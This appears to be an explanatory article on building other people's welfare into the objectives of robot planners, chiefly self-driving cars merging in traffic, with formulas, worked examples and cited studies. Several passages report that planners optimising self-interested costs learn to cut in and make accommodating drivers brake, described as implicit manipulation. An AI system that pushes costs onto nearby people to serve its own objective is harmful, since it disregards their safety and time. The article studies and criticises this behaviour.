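# Adding the welfare of nearby people to a robot's objective

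## What does a robot's objective say about the people around it?

A robot that plans its own movements uses software to search for those that best meet its objective, a quantity its designers specify. They can write the objective as a cost to minimise or a reward to maximise, since a reward is a cost with its sign reversed. A self-driving car's objective typically covers progress towards the destination, the avoidance of collisions and a smooth ride for the passenger. Robotics researchers have proposed adding a welfare term, meaning any term that depends on how well other people fare, such as the driver in the next lane or a pedestrian at the kerb. Much of their work deals with merging, because in dense traffic a merge seldom succeeds unless another driver makes room.

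### How a planner chooses a movement

One example is a car on a ramp that must enter a busy highway lane before the ramp ends. Driverless cars have already done this in commercial service. In *Waymo expands robotaxi service to freeways across San Francisco, LA, and Phoenix*, Jacobs described how Waymo's robotaxis merge, change lanes and exit on their own. California regulators later barred them from the state's freeways, and Waymo suspended highway driving nationwide. According to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, the regulators' complaints concerned closed lanes, construction zones and a police roadblock.

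The planner, the part of the software that decides where to drive, repeats the same loop many times a second. It uses the positions and speeds of the surrounding cars to predict where they will be over the next moments. It compares possible trajectories for its own car, such as speeding up to enter ahead of an approaching car or slowing down to enter behind it, and adds up each one's score over a short stretch of future, the planning horizon. Then it carries out only the first step of the best-scoring trajectory, takes new measurements and plans again. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) uses a horizon of ten steps of a tenth of a second each in its simulations. A short horizon limits the computation and suits sensors with limited range, and replanning corrects earlier mistakes.

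In symbols, the planner minimises

$$C_R = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} c_R(x^k, u_R^k, u_H^k),$$

where $x^k$ is the state of the traffic at step $k$, $u_R^k$ is what the robot does (steering and acceleration), $u_H^k$ is what the human driver does, and $N$ is the length of the horizon. The cost of a single step, $c_R$, is a weighted sum. Sun and colleagues build theirs from the squared difference between the car's speed and the speed limit, the car's own jerk (how abruptly its acceleration changes) and steering rate, its distance from the target lane, and a safety term that adds $e^{-d}$ for every surrounding car at distance $d$, so that the penalty climbs steeply as two cars draw close. This is a self-interested cost: it covers the robot's own task, safety and comfort. The driver in the busy lane affects it at one point only, through the distance between the two cars.

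A robot's behavior depends on the weights in its objective as much as on the terms. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a language model turns a verbal description of a merge into weights for a planner. When the description specified a clear and safe gap, the car kept its distance and then drove slowly after the merge. When the description ruled out any risk of collision, the model gave risk little weight, and the car accelerated hard and crashed.

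Some robots instead learn their behaviour through reinforcement learning. A program tries out actions, often in simulation, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more reward. Much of the search then happens in training rather than on the road, but the learned behaviour depends on the designers' objective in the same way.

### Predicting people and keeping clear of them

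Any planner for the ramp needs a forecast of what the other drivers will do. The traditional method makes the forecast first and plans around it. The forecast may be that each driver will hold their present speed, or it may be a more elaborate prediction learned from data. In either case, it stays the same whatever the ramp car does, so the planner treats people as moving obstacles.

That makes cars drive timidly. Anca Dragan, a roboticist at Berkeley and a co-author of *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, told Craig, Chari and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamical Systems*, that such cars never merge in traffic without a big enough gap and can get stuck at an intersection because people keep coming. They are physically safe but not very effective. Among pedestrians, the same problem is called the freezing robot problem. The test case in *Dual Control for Interactive Autonomous Merging with Model Predictive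 Diffusion* (2025) shows why waiting does not always help. Traffic is congested, the merge window ends, and the car can get in only by interacting with one of several drivers, whose friendliness it has to estimate on the way.

### Predicting how people will react

In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) replaced the fixed forecast with a model of how drivers react to the car. They assumed that a driver's next move depends on what the car does, so the planner should predict the driver's reaction to each plan before comparing plans.

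To do that, it also needs an objective for the driver. The team inferred one from observed behaviour using inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the behaviour roughly optimises the objective. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017), the doctoral thesis that sets out the method at length, describes demonstrations by one person in a driving simulator. From these, the algorithm estimated how much weight that person gave to staying on the road, keeping to the middle of a lane, going fast, pointing the right way and avoiding collisions.

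The planner then assumes that the driver will choose a best response, the action that is best for the driver given what the car does. With $R_H$ for the driver's reward and $R_R$ for the robot's, both over the whole horizon:

$$u_H^*(u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x, u_R, u_H), \qquad u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x, u_R, u_H^*(u_R)\big).$$

The car acts first and the driver responds. A full game, in which each tries to influence the other, would take far too much computation, and Sadigh adds that people do not solve such games in everyday tasks.

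In a poster about the work, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues compare the two kinds of planner. When the planner treats the human driver as a moving obstacle, the car plans conservatively and merges behind, but when it treats the driver as someone who responds, the car merges ahead and relies on the driver to brake.

An example with invented numbers shows how this happens without any change to the objective. Suppose the ramp car loses 1 unit of time if it enters ahead of the approaching driver and 4 if it enters behind. A collision would add 100 to its loss. If the car enters ahead, the driver has to brake hard, which is a loss of 6 for the driver.

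| Plan | Car's cost, if the forecast has the driver holding speed | Car's cost, if the model has the driver braking | Driver's cost after braking or carrying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter ahead | 101 | 1 | 6 |
| Enter behind | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Under the fixed forecast, the car waits because entering ahead of the driver appears to lead to a crash. The response model correctly predicts that the driver will brake, so entering ahead becomes the better plan for the car. The switch leaves the car 3 units better off and the driver 6 units worse off, but neither decision takes the last column into account.

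The mathematics makes the same point more generally. When the planner asks how a small change in its own movement would alter its reward, the answer has two parts:

$$\frac{dR_R}{du_R} = \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_R} + \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_H}\,\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R}.$$

The term $\partial R_R/\partial u_R$ is the direct effect of the car's movement on its own reward. The product after the plus sign is the effect through the driver, which is how far the driver's action shifts multiplied by how much that shift changes the car's reward. A planner with a fixed forecast of the driver's actions effectively sets this product to zero. Restoring it lets the car also improve its reward by changing what other people do. The planner uses the driver's own reward only to compute the driver's reaction. Such a planner can work out how much any plan will reduce the driver's reward,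 as Sun and colleagues observe, but a self-interested objective gives it no reason to use that figure.

Sadigh and colleagues tested the model's predictions on ten licensed drivers in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. When the car merged in front of them to slow them down, they drove significantly slower than in the control condition (p < 0.0001), though not exactly as predicted. But the researchers had given the car an explicit bonus for low human speed, so the experiment shows that people brake for a car that cuts in, and that a planner can rely on this, but not that a merely self-interested objective leads a car to cut in. The evidence for that step comes from simulated drivers. Sadigh and colleagues report that a car whose only purpose was to reach its own goal faster merged in front of a simulated human, and the self-interested car of Sun and colleagues squeezed into a small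 gap and made the simulated human brake. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, likewise found that a car that takes people's reactions into account drives more efficiently than one that treats them as moving obstacles to avoid.

The response model does not determine who benefits. In another of Sadigh's experiments, the researchers rewarded the car for getting the human through an intersection first, and significantly more participants crossed ahead of it. In the simulations, the car did this by backing up slightly.

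### Better planning, harder driving

He, Dong and Li (2025), in *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model*, use a planner of this sort to persuade simulated drivers at an intersection to adopt the planner's preferred intention. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) reports another that completed 75% of its merges into an adjacent lane, while four comparison planners completed between 37.5% and 62.5%. Each planner had only twenty runs, so the lead over the best comparison planner is two or three merges, which is weak evidence. The distances may be more informative. The comparison planner that consistently overestimated risk merged least often and ended an average of 9.2 metres from the other vehicle, compared with 5.9 metres for the new planner.

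In an on-ramp test, the new planner correctly inferred that the approaching vehicle would not yield, and waited. A better model of other drivers therefore lets the car cut in ahead of those who will give way and hold back from those who will not, so the most accommodating drivers are inconvenienced most.

Sun and colleagues (2018) argue that as optimisation improves, cars go from too conservative to too aggressive, and their behaviour exposes the incentives in the cost function. Leaving other people out of the cost function did little harm while planners were crude, because a car that cannot foresee how people will react stays out of their way. That caution disappears as the car's model of people improves. Dragan said more broadly in her interview that AI systems that get better at optimising the objectives people give them commonly produce consequences that nobody intended. Lazar, Chandrasekher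 and colleagues write in *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) that a car that optimises its own reward can implicitly manipulate the driver next to it.

Something similar has happened in San Francisco, though perhaps for other reasons. Waymo's cars used to always let the other driver go first at a tied four-way stop, as the reporter Katherine Bindley recalled in NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025). The company then deliberately made them "confidently assertive". Neither that interview nor Bindley's newspaper article explains what changed in the software, so the episode doesn't show that a response model was responsible. Waymo argues that a car which is too passive disrupts traffic, and a car that hesitates on a ramp probably does delay those behind it. A company manager quoted in SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025)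 also claimed that assertive cars are more predictable; SFist had not seen the data behind the accompanying claim that they are safer. Timid driving therefore causes problems for other people too, and a self-interested objective also leaves those out.

### Costs that fall on someone else

Economists call the effects missing from the robot's objective externalities. An externality is a cost or benefit that one party's decision brings to people who had no part in it, and that the deciding party neither pays for nor gets paid for. The textbook example is a factory that pollutes a river. Traffic has many milder ones. Sadigh (2020), in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, notes that the road network as a whole may become very inefficient when all drivers choose their routes selfishly. The classic remedy, which goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, is a tax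 equal to the damage, so that the polluter bears the cost. A welfare term in a robot's objective works in much the same way, and its weight corresponds to the tax rate.

The safety term in a robot's objective protects other drivers from collisions, since avoiding a crash is in both parties' interest, but it does not protect their comfort or their time. The comfort term in the cost function of Sun and colleagues measures the jerk of the robot's own car and leaves out the jerk of the car behind. When the driver behind brakes hard, the distance between the cars recovers and the robot's safety cost falls, so the driver's effort counts as a gain for the robot. If a driver loses five seconds but stays at a safe distance, the robot's cost does not change.

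Fear is a partial exception, since people tend to fear cars that come close and the safety term penalises closeness. But fear depends on more than distance. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) spoke to a man who had been using a crosswalk in front of a Waymo. The car didn't touch him, but it caught him off guard by accelerating as soon as he had cleared its front.

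Crash statistics also don't measure how much robotaxis annoy people nearby, and passengers don't notice it either. Domonoske's *Are robotaxis finally here?* (2026) reports an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety finding that Waymo's vehicles are in crashes 68% less often than human drivers. That is a substantial benefit to everyone on the road, even if the comparison group included very bad drivers. But the Los Angeles Times' *Waymos are convenient, safe and increasingly obnoxious* (2026) describes neighbours who lose sleep to honking robotaxis, and a court dispute over round-the-clock beeping at charging stations in Santa Monica.

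Designers can add other people's welfare to the objective in several ways. For example, the courtesy term of Sun and colleagues penalises the car for leaving another driver worse off. Other formulas use social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how a person weighs their own reward against someone else's. How does such a term change what a car does? And is it enough to make a robot considerate? The robot's model of what people want may be wrong, other drivers may learn to exploit a car that gives way, and a favour to one person can delay the next.

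## How can another person's welfare be written into the objective?

The simplest welfare term is the other person's cost multiplied by a weight. For a car and one human driver, the planner minimises

$$C_R = C_{\text{self}} + \lambda\, C_H,$$

where $C_{\text{self}}$ is the self-interested cost and $C_H$ is the driver's cost over the same horizon, after the driver has reacted to the car's plan. With λ = 0 the car is selfish again. With λ = 1 a unit of the driver's cost counts as much as a unit of the car's own, and with λ = 2 the car will accept up to two units of cost to spare the driver one. A planner that predicts the driver's reactions can already compute $C_H$.

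Choosing λ is harder. Sun and colleagues suggest that designers could learn it from human driving, or set it higher than that, particularly when the car has no passengers, but they concede that the right trade-off is difficult to find. Part of the difficulty is that λ is an exchange rate between two scales, neither of which has a natural unit. A driver's cost adds up squared speed errors, jerk and penalties for closeness. If an engineer doubles the whole cost function, the driver's predicted behavior stays the same, but the car gives the driver's cost twice as much weight at the same λ. So a value of λ that works in one car may have a quite different effect in another.

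### An angle instead of a weight

Several research groups have borrowed their weight from psychology, where researchers often express social value orientation (SVO) as an angle. In 2019 Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, gave each driver in their model of traffic an angle φ and assumed that the driver maximises

$$g = \cos\varphi \; r_{\text{self}} + \sin\varphi \; r_{\text{other}},$$

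where $r_{\text{self}}$ and $r_{\text{other}}$ are the two parties' rewards. They name four points on the scale:

| Orientation | Angle φ | Equivalent λ | What the driver maximises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 90° | none (infinite) | the other's reward alone |
| Prosocial | 45° | 1 | the sum of both rewards |
| Egoistic | 0° | 0 | their own reward alone |
| Competitive | −45° | −1 | their lead over the other |

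The column for λ comes from dividing the formula by cos φ, which gives $r_{\text{self}} + \tan\varphi \; r_{\text{other}}$, so λ = tan φ. Because cos φ is positive for every angle between −90° and 90°, the division doesn't change which plan scores best, and the SVO form is the weighted sum in another notation. The angle lets researchers compare drivers with the people in psychological studies, once they have estimated it from observed driving. It can also express pure altruism without an infinite weight. But equal increases in the angle don't add equal weight to the other person's welfare. Going from 45° to 60° raises λ from 1 to 1.7, while going from 75° to 85° raises it from 3.7 to 11.4.

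The formula also works as a reward for reinforcement learning. In *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation*, Crosato, Shum and colleagues (2022) used it to train simulated cars in encounters with a crossing pedestrian, with angles limited to between 0° and 90°. Schwarting's planner has to solve a game between all the drivers while the car is moving, whereas training in advance completes most of that computation before the car drives.

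Whether an angle of 45° gives both parties equal weight depends on what goes into the second reward. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy*, a 2026 paper on congestion at bottlenecks, multiplies a vehicle's own delay by the cosine of the angle and the marginal social cost by the sine. The marginal social cost is the delay that one more vehicle choosing the same manoeuvre adds to the whole system. That total includes the vehicle's own delay, which is therefore counted twice, so at 45° other people's delay gets half the weight of the vehicle's own. At 90° the vehicle minimises everyone's delay, including its own, rather than sacrificing itself for others.

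Even with a clean division into self and other, a weighted sum doesn't account for how evenly the reward is split. At 45°, five units of reward for each driver score the same as ten for one and none for the other. However, Schwarting and colleagues cite findings that real prosocial people tend to reduce such gaps.

*SocialDriveGen* (2025), which generates varied traffic scenarios for simulation, raises two further objections. One is that a single angle cannot distinguish a reckless driver, who cares little about anyone's welfare including their own, from a selfish driver, who cares a great deal about their own. The angle's tangent gives only the ratio between the two weights. This matters more for describing humans than for designing a robot, because engineers set the weight on the robot's own safety separately.

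The other objection applies to all the formulas in this section. The "other's reward" usually includes the other driver's goal, which nobody else can see, so *SocialDriveGen* argues that altruism can realistically cover only things like the other driver's safety and comfort. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, assume that the car knows the human's whole cost function. That assumption is fairly safe on a highway, where nearly everyone wants to keep going at about the same speed, but less so at a junction, where a driver may not have signalled. Still, a car that left goals out entirely would ignore lost time, which is much of what a driver loses when someone cuts in.

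### Charging the robot only for making things worse

A weighted sum includes every cost the driver bears, whether or not the robot had anything to do with it. Sun and colleagues wanted their car to answer only for the inconvenience it brings. Their courtesy term therefore compares the driver's cost with a baseline $B$, the cost the driver would have had in some alternative situation:

$$C_R = C_{\text{self}} + \lambda \max\{0,\; C_H - B\}.$$

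The difference $C_H - B$ is the imposed cost. The "max" sets negative values to zero, so the car gets no credit for leaving the driver better off than in the baseline.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a car can cut in close ahead of a driver, merge ahead with a large gap, or merge behind. The driver's baseline cost, when nobody disturbs them, is 4.

| Plan | Car's own cost | Driver's cost | Imposed cost | Total at λ = 0.1 | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 4 |
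|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in close | 2 | 9 | 5 | **2.5** | 7 | 22 |
| Merge with a large gap | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3.1 | **4** | 7 |
| Merge behind | 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 6 | **6** |

Cutting in close has a total cost of 2 + 5λ and leaving the large gap has a total cost of 3 + λ, so the car switches to the large gap when λ passes 0.25. It switches to merging behind when λ passes 3, the point where those two options have equal cost. On the SVO scale, these thresholds are angles of about 14° and 72°. A planner that could choose any gap, rather than one of three options, would change more gradually. In the simulated lane changes of Sun and colleagues, the gap widened as λ rose.

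A higher weight on the driver's welfare can make the car and the driver worse off in total. Together they lose 8 units if the car takes the large gap and 10 if it merges behind. A car with λ above 3 still merges behind, giving up three more units of its own to save the driver one.

In this example, the car would have chosen the same plans with the plain weighted sum. The totals would be 2 + 9λ, 3 + 5λ and 6 + 4λ, each 4λ more than with the courtesy term, so the car would still switch plans at λ = 0.25 and λ = 3. Whether the courtesy term can lead to a different choice than the plain sum depends on the baseline.

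### Worse than what?

Sun and colleagues try out three baselines, since they find it unclear what the best case for the driver should be:

- With the robot absent, $B = \min_{u_H} C_H(x, u_H)$. The driver plans as if the car were not on the road.
- With the robot fully helpful, $B = \min_{u_H,\,u_R} C_H(x, u_R, u_H)$. Both cars move in whatever way is best for the driver, so the robot might brake to let the driver change lanes ahead of it.
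- With the robot carrying on as before, $B = \min_{u_H} C_H(x, u_R^{t-1}, u_H)$. The robot repeats its last control input $u_R^{t-1}$ over the whole horizon, typically by holding its speed, and the driver makes the best of that.

The paper calls the robot-absent baseline very generous because in reality the car is there. It also questions whether full helpfulness is a fair standard for a car that may have a passenger with needs of their own, and so it turns to the carrying-on baseline.

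In the simulated lane changes and left turns, the choice of baseline made no difference, because the human driver would have held their speed under all three. Separating the baselines required another scenario, in which a human driver is about to turn right and the robot car is coming from the human's left, going straight. If the robot car were absent or fully helpful, the human would turn at once, so the baseline cost is low. If it carries on, the human has to slow down first, so the baseline cost is high. The courteous robot car braked and let the human turn under either low baseline, but went first under the high one.

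Some invented numbers show why:

| Plan | Car's own cost | Driver's cost | Imposed cost if the baseline is 4 | Imposed cost if the baseline is 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go first | 2 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Yield | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

With a baseline of 4, going first costs the car 2 + 4λ and yielding costs 5, so the car yields once λ exceeds 0.75. With a baseline of 8, neither plan leaves the driver worse off than the baseline, so the courtesy term is zero for both plans and the car never yields, however large λ is. It would still go first if yielding cost it 2.01, even though yielding would then add only 0.01 to its own cost and lower the driver's cost by 4.

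Few human drivers would think this rude, because most traffic codes give a car going straight on priority over one turning into its path. The carrying-on baseline agrees with the priority rule in this scenario only by coincidence, because it is based on the robot's last movement, not on who has the right of way. If a robot car has just begun to steer into another driver's lane, "carrying on as before" at the next planning step means continuing to steer into that lane, and the baseline then includes the other driver's braking. The formula therefore penalises the decision to finish cutting in much less than the decision to start.

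Philosophers and computer scientists who try to define harm also have difficulty choosing a baseline. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) count an event as harmful when it causes someone to end up below a default level of utility, and they accept that people may disagree about the right default. In one of their examples, an automated car detects a stationary car ahead, eight seconds from impact. Alerting Bob, who is in the driver's seat, would take ten seconds, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him. He would have been injured much more severely if the car had done nothing. But Bob believes that he could have swerved around the obstacle if the car had alerted him, and compared with that outcome he is worse off. Beckers and colleagues consider it a strength of their definition that it makes such disputes explicit. A robot's designers can't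 settle the baseline through better modelling alone, because choosing one partly means deciding what people on the road owe each other.

### When the baseline makes no difference

Without the cut-off at zero, none of these baselines would affect what the car does. The objective would be

$$C_{\text{self}} + \lambda\,(C_H - B) = \big(C_{\text{self}} + \lambda\, C_H\big) - \lambda B.$$

All three baselines are fixed before the car compares its plans. They may depend on the traffic or on what the car just did, but not on the plan it is about to choose. Subtracting the same number from every plan's score cannot change which score is lowest. In the right turn with a baseline of 8, going first would score 2 and yielding would score 5 − 4λ, so the car would yield when λ is above 0.75, as it would with a baseline of 4.

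The courtesy term can differ from a weighted sum only when its cut-off takes effect, which requires a plan that leaves the driver better off than the baseline. Under the fully helpful baseline no such plan exists, because $B$ is already the lowest cost that any combination of movements can give the driver. The courtesy term then ranks all plans as the weighted sum does.

The same is largely true of the robot-absent baseline. In the cost functions of Sun and colleagues, the robot affects a driver directly through the penalty for closeness, which is never negative. Removing the robot removes that penalty, so when the two cars are alone, no plan can leave the driver better off than if the robot were absent. With more vehicles around, a plan can do so, for example by holding up a third car that would otherwise have got in the driver's way. So in encounters between one robot and one driver, the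 carrying-on baseline is the only one of the three that makes the courtesy term differ from a weighted sum. In the right turn, the difference is that this baseline lets the car go first.

This undermines one of the reasons Sun and colleagues give for not using the driver's plain cost, which is that a car penalized for costs it did not cause might become too conservative. Suppose the driver is stuck behind a slow truck and the robot car can't do anything about it. The resulting cost is the same under each of the car's plans, so it raises every plan's total equally and doesn't affect which one the car chooses.

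A baseline can still be useful to a robot that learns. In *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) train automated vehicles to choose routes through a city. Vehicle $i$ receives the reward

$$r_i = -e_i(\mathbf{u}) - \beta \sum_{j \neq i} \big(e_j(\mathbf{u}) - e_j(\mathbf{u}^{-i})\big),$$

where $e_j(\mathbf{u})$ is the travel time of vehicle $j$ when everyone takes the routes $\mathbf{u}$, and $e_j(\mathbf{u}^{-i})$ is its travel time in a second simulation without vehicle $i$. The weight β plays the part of λ. This is a robot-absent baseline with no cut-off, so a vehicle that speeds others up gets credit for it.

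If the other vehicles keep to their routes, subtracting $e_j(\mathbf{u}^{-i})$ doesn't change which route is best for vehicle $i$, but it makes that route easier to learn. A learning program gets one number per simulated day, and everyone else's travel times vary for many reasons. The subtraction removes most of the variation that vehicle $i$ didn't cause. Psarou and colleagues relate their reward to difference rewards, an older technique for giving each member of a team credit for its own contribution. With β = 1 the two are the same, and the reward is minus the travel time that the vehicle's presence adds to the whole system. Training 400 automated vehicles for 10,000 days with this method would take four million extra simulations, so the team also tested a version that runs them only for the most influential vehicles.

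### Does loss aversion justify the cut-off?

Sun and colleagues also use prospect theory to argue for giving the car no credit when it leaves a driver better off. According to this psychological account of how people make choices, people judge outcomes against a reference point and give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Sun and colleagues reason that if the baseline is the driver's reference point, the car's objective should give more weight to avoiding inconvenience than to providing convenience.

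That much follows from the theory, but their formula goes further by giving gains no weight. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found that losses count 1.955 times as much as gains on average (95% interval 1.82 to 2.10), so a gain is worth about half as much as an equal loss.

Estimates for travel time are more relevant to driving. De Borger and Fosgerau (2008), in *Discrete choices and the trade-off between money and time*, asked more than 2,000 car drivers to choose between variations on a recent trip that differed in time and cost. Drivers wanted about four times as much money to accept a slower trip as they would pay to save the same amount of time. In the simplest version of the model, this factor is the loss aversion for time multiplied by the loss aversion for money. Since the drivers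 were more loss-averse about time than about money, loss aversion for time alone would lie between 2 and 4. Although this is strong loss aversion, the drivers were still willing to pay for a faster trip.

The effect may not be this large for the small losses that one merge causes. *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses* (Zeif and Yechiam, 2022) reports five experiments, with 2,001 participants in all, that presented gains and losses symmetrically and in random order. Participants showed no loss aversion for small amounts of money. The ratio was 1.16 for losses averaging $40 and 1.54 for losses of around $100. A merge usually delays another driver by a few seconds, which is worth far less than either amount. However, people may weigh time in traffic differently from money in a gamble. De Borger and Fosgerau found a stronger effect for time than for money, although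 their choices were also hypothetical. None of these studies measured how drivers feel about a second or two of braking.

A car could take account of loss aversion without ignoring gains. Suppose that losses relative to the baseline count λ per unit and gains count λ/k, where k is the ratio between the two. In the right turn with a baseline of 8, yielding leaves the driver 4 units better off than the baseline, so its total is 5 − 4λ/k against 2 for going first. The car yields when λ exceeds 0.75k:

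| Weight on losses relative to gains (k) | λ above which the car yields |
|---|---|
| 1 (no loss aversion) | 0.75 |
| 1.955 (average in Brown and colleagues) | 1.47 |
| 4 (upper end for travel time) | 3 |
| Cut-off at zero | never |

Even under the strongest loss aversion in the table, a car that gives enough weight to the driver's welfare lets the driver turn. The cut-off corresponds to an infinite k, and no estimate of k is close to that.

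In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) propose an objective with two weights of this kind, but for moral reasons. They compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. One never makes anybody worse off, while the other kills some patients who would have recovered without it, one in ten of all those treated. An objective based only on survival rates scores the treatments equally, but doctors prefer the one that harms no one. Richens and colleagues define harm as the amount by which someone falls below what a default action would have given them, which is the same cut-off as in the courtesy term. They subtract this harm from ordinary utility with an extra weight, so harm counts more than benefit, but benefit still counts in full.

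Many people think that a car must not make others worse off but has no duty to do them favours, and a passenger in a hurry may well agree. This view is probably a better defence of courtesy than loss aversion, because it supports a cut-off whatever psychologists find about losses and gains. But it also needs a baseline that people recognise as the point where favours begin, and the robot's last control input is a weak candidate.

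### Measuring the change in behaviour

Sun was also an author of a variant that does not compare costs at all. In Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data*, courtesy means not disturbing what the other driver was going to do. The planner predicts how probable each of the other driver's possible actions is, once with the robot absent ($P_0$) and once given the robot's plan ($P_u$). Its prediction is that an action becomes exponentially more likely the more reward it brings the driver. The courtesy reward is

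$$R_{\text{courtesy}} = e^{-D}, \qquad D = \sum_a P_0(a)\,\ln\frac{P_0(a)}{P_u(a)}.$$

The quantity $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, so a robot that changes nothing gets the full reward of 1.

For example, say a driver alone on the road would hold their speed with 90% probability and brake with 10% probability. If the robot leaves a generous gap, the probabilities become 80% and 20%, $D$ is 0.04 and the reward is 0.96. If the robot cuts in and the driver becomes 80% likely to brake, $D$ is 1.15 and the reward drops to 0.32.

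Wang and colleagues simulated a car entering a roundabout while another was already driving in it. When courtesy was the entering car's only aim, the two cars kept 10.3 metres apart on average and the encounter lasted 4.4 seconds. With a self-interested objective, they kept 8.7 metres apart and the encounter lasted 4.6 seconds. The courteous car sped up to leave more room behind it when it was nearer to the point where their paths met, and otherwise it braked. The conditions were favourable, since the other car was also automated and had exact information about what the entering car would do.

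The measure suits a planner that is unsure how a driver will react, because it uses the whole range of reactions instead of a single best response. But a change in behaviour is an imperfect proxy for a loss of welfare. Suppose a robot follows so closely that every option the driver has becomes worse by the same amount. The probabilities of the driver's reactions depend only on the differences between the options, so they don't change and the robot keeps its full courtesy reward. A term based on the driver's cost would include the whole loss.

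The courtesy reward can also drop when the other driver loses nothing. A driver choosing between two equally good lanes is no worse off if the robot takes one of them. But if that makes the occupied lane 3 units worse, the chance that the driver picks it falls from 50% to about 5%, and the courtesy reward drops to 0.43. The reward also can't go below zero, so once a robot has thoroughly changed the other driver's plans, disrupting them further lowers the reward by almost nothing, whereas the weighted sum keeps falling with every additional unit the driver loses.

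## How does a car merge differently when it counts other drivers' costs?

A merging car can make things easier for the driver behind it by leaving a larger gap when it merges or by letting that driver go first. In Sun and colleagues' simulated lane changes, the robot car did one or the other, depending on the two cars' starting speeds.

When both cars began at 0.85 metres per second in adjacent lanes, the car with λ = 0 moved in just ahead of the human, who had to brake. With a moderate λ, it left a larger gap and the human braked less. With the highest λ, the gap was large enough for the human to hold their speed. When both cars began at 0.9 metres per second, the selfish car accelerated and cut in ahead, but the courteous one slowed and merged behind.

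These speeds are low because the simulated world is one-tenth the size of the real one. Multiplying the distances by ten gives starting speeds of about 31 and 32 km/h and a speed limit of 36 km/h, which is closer to city traffic than to highway traffic. A difference of less than 2 km/h in starting speed made the courteous car merge behind the human instead of ahead. The speed limit is probably the reason, because a car that starts closer to the limit can accelerate less to pull away from the human before it changes lanes.

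Sun and colleagues also simulated a left turn across the path of an oncoming human driver. The selfish car turned at once and forced the human to brake. The courteous car drove to the middle of the intersection, waited there until the human had passed, and then turned. It behaved similarly when it had to use the oncoming lane to get around an obstacle in its own.

### How much the simulations prove

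For the lane change that began at 0.85 metres per second, Sun and colleagues plotted the human's inconvenience against λ and found that it fell as λ rose. The mathematics all but guarantees this. Let $S$ be the robot's own cost under a plan and $I$ the imposed cost. Suppose plan $a$ is best at the weight $\lambda_1$ and plan $b$ is best at a higher weight $\lambda_2$. Then

$$S_a + \lambda_1 I_a \le S_b + \lambda_1 I_b, \qquad S_b + \lambda_2 I_b \le S_a + \lambda_2 I_a.$$

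Adding the two inequalities and cancelling common terms leaves $(\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)(I_b - I_a) \le 0$, so $I_b$ cannot exceed $I_a$. Raising the weight therefore never makes an exact planner choose a plan with a higher imposed cost. The planner in these simulations finds only approximate solutions and replans every tenth of a second, so the proof covers each planning step rather than the whole drive. Still, the falling curve mainly confirms that the program works. The simulations are more informative about the form courtesy takes, such as leaving a wider gap, merging behind the human or waiting.

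The planner looks only one second ahead. At full scale, a car doing 31 km/h covers about 8.5 metres in that time, or roughly two car lengths. A lane change usually takes several seconds, so the courteous car never evaluates the whole manoeuvre at once and cannot account for a delay that builds up later.

The "human" in these simulations was a second planner that always chose its best response, and the robot had access to that planner's cost function. Sun and colleagues justify their courtesy term by appealing to loss aversion, but their simulated driver was as rational as the software allowed. They also measure inconvenience with the same function that the robot minimises, so the simulation ignores anything a real driver minds that the function leaves out, such as the surprise of a car appearing alongside.

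### Making room from the highway

A car already on the highway can also take other drivers' costs into account. In *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) trained four automated cars to make room for a car on the ramp, in traffic with twenty simulated human drivers.

Formulas controlled those drivers. The intelligent driver model, which traffic researchers use widely, sets a driver's acceleration to

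$$\dot v = a_{\max}\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{d^*}{d}\right)^2\right],$$

where $v$ is the driver's speed, $v_0$ the speed they would like, $d$ the distance to the car ahead and $d^*$ the distance they want to keep, which grows with their speed and with how fast they are closing in. On an empty road the driver accelerates towards $v_0$. As $d$ shrinks towards $d^*$, they ease off and then brake. The formula responds only to the car ahead, so a driver who follows it does not slow down out of kindness to someone on the ramp.

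A companion formula called MOBIL, which has its own welfare term, determines when the drivers change lanes. The driver multiplies the acceleration that the cars behind would gain or lose by a "politeness factor" and adds the result to the acceleration they would gain themselves. They change lanes if the total passes a threshold and nobody has to brake too hard. Toghi and colleagues drew the politeness factors from measurements of people's social value orientation. But the factor affects only lane changes, so even the most polite drivers never brake to open a gap.

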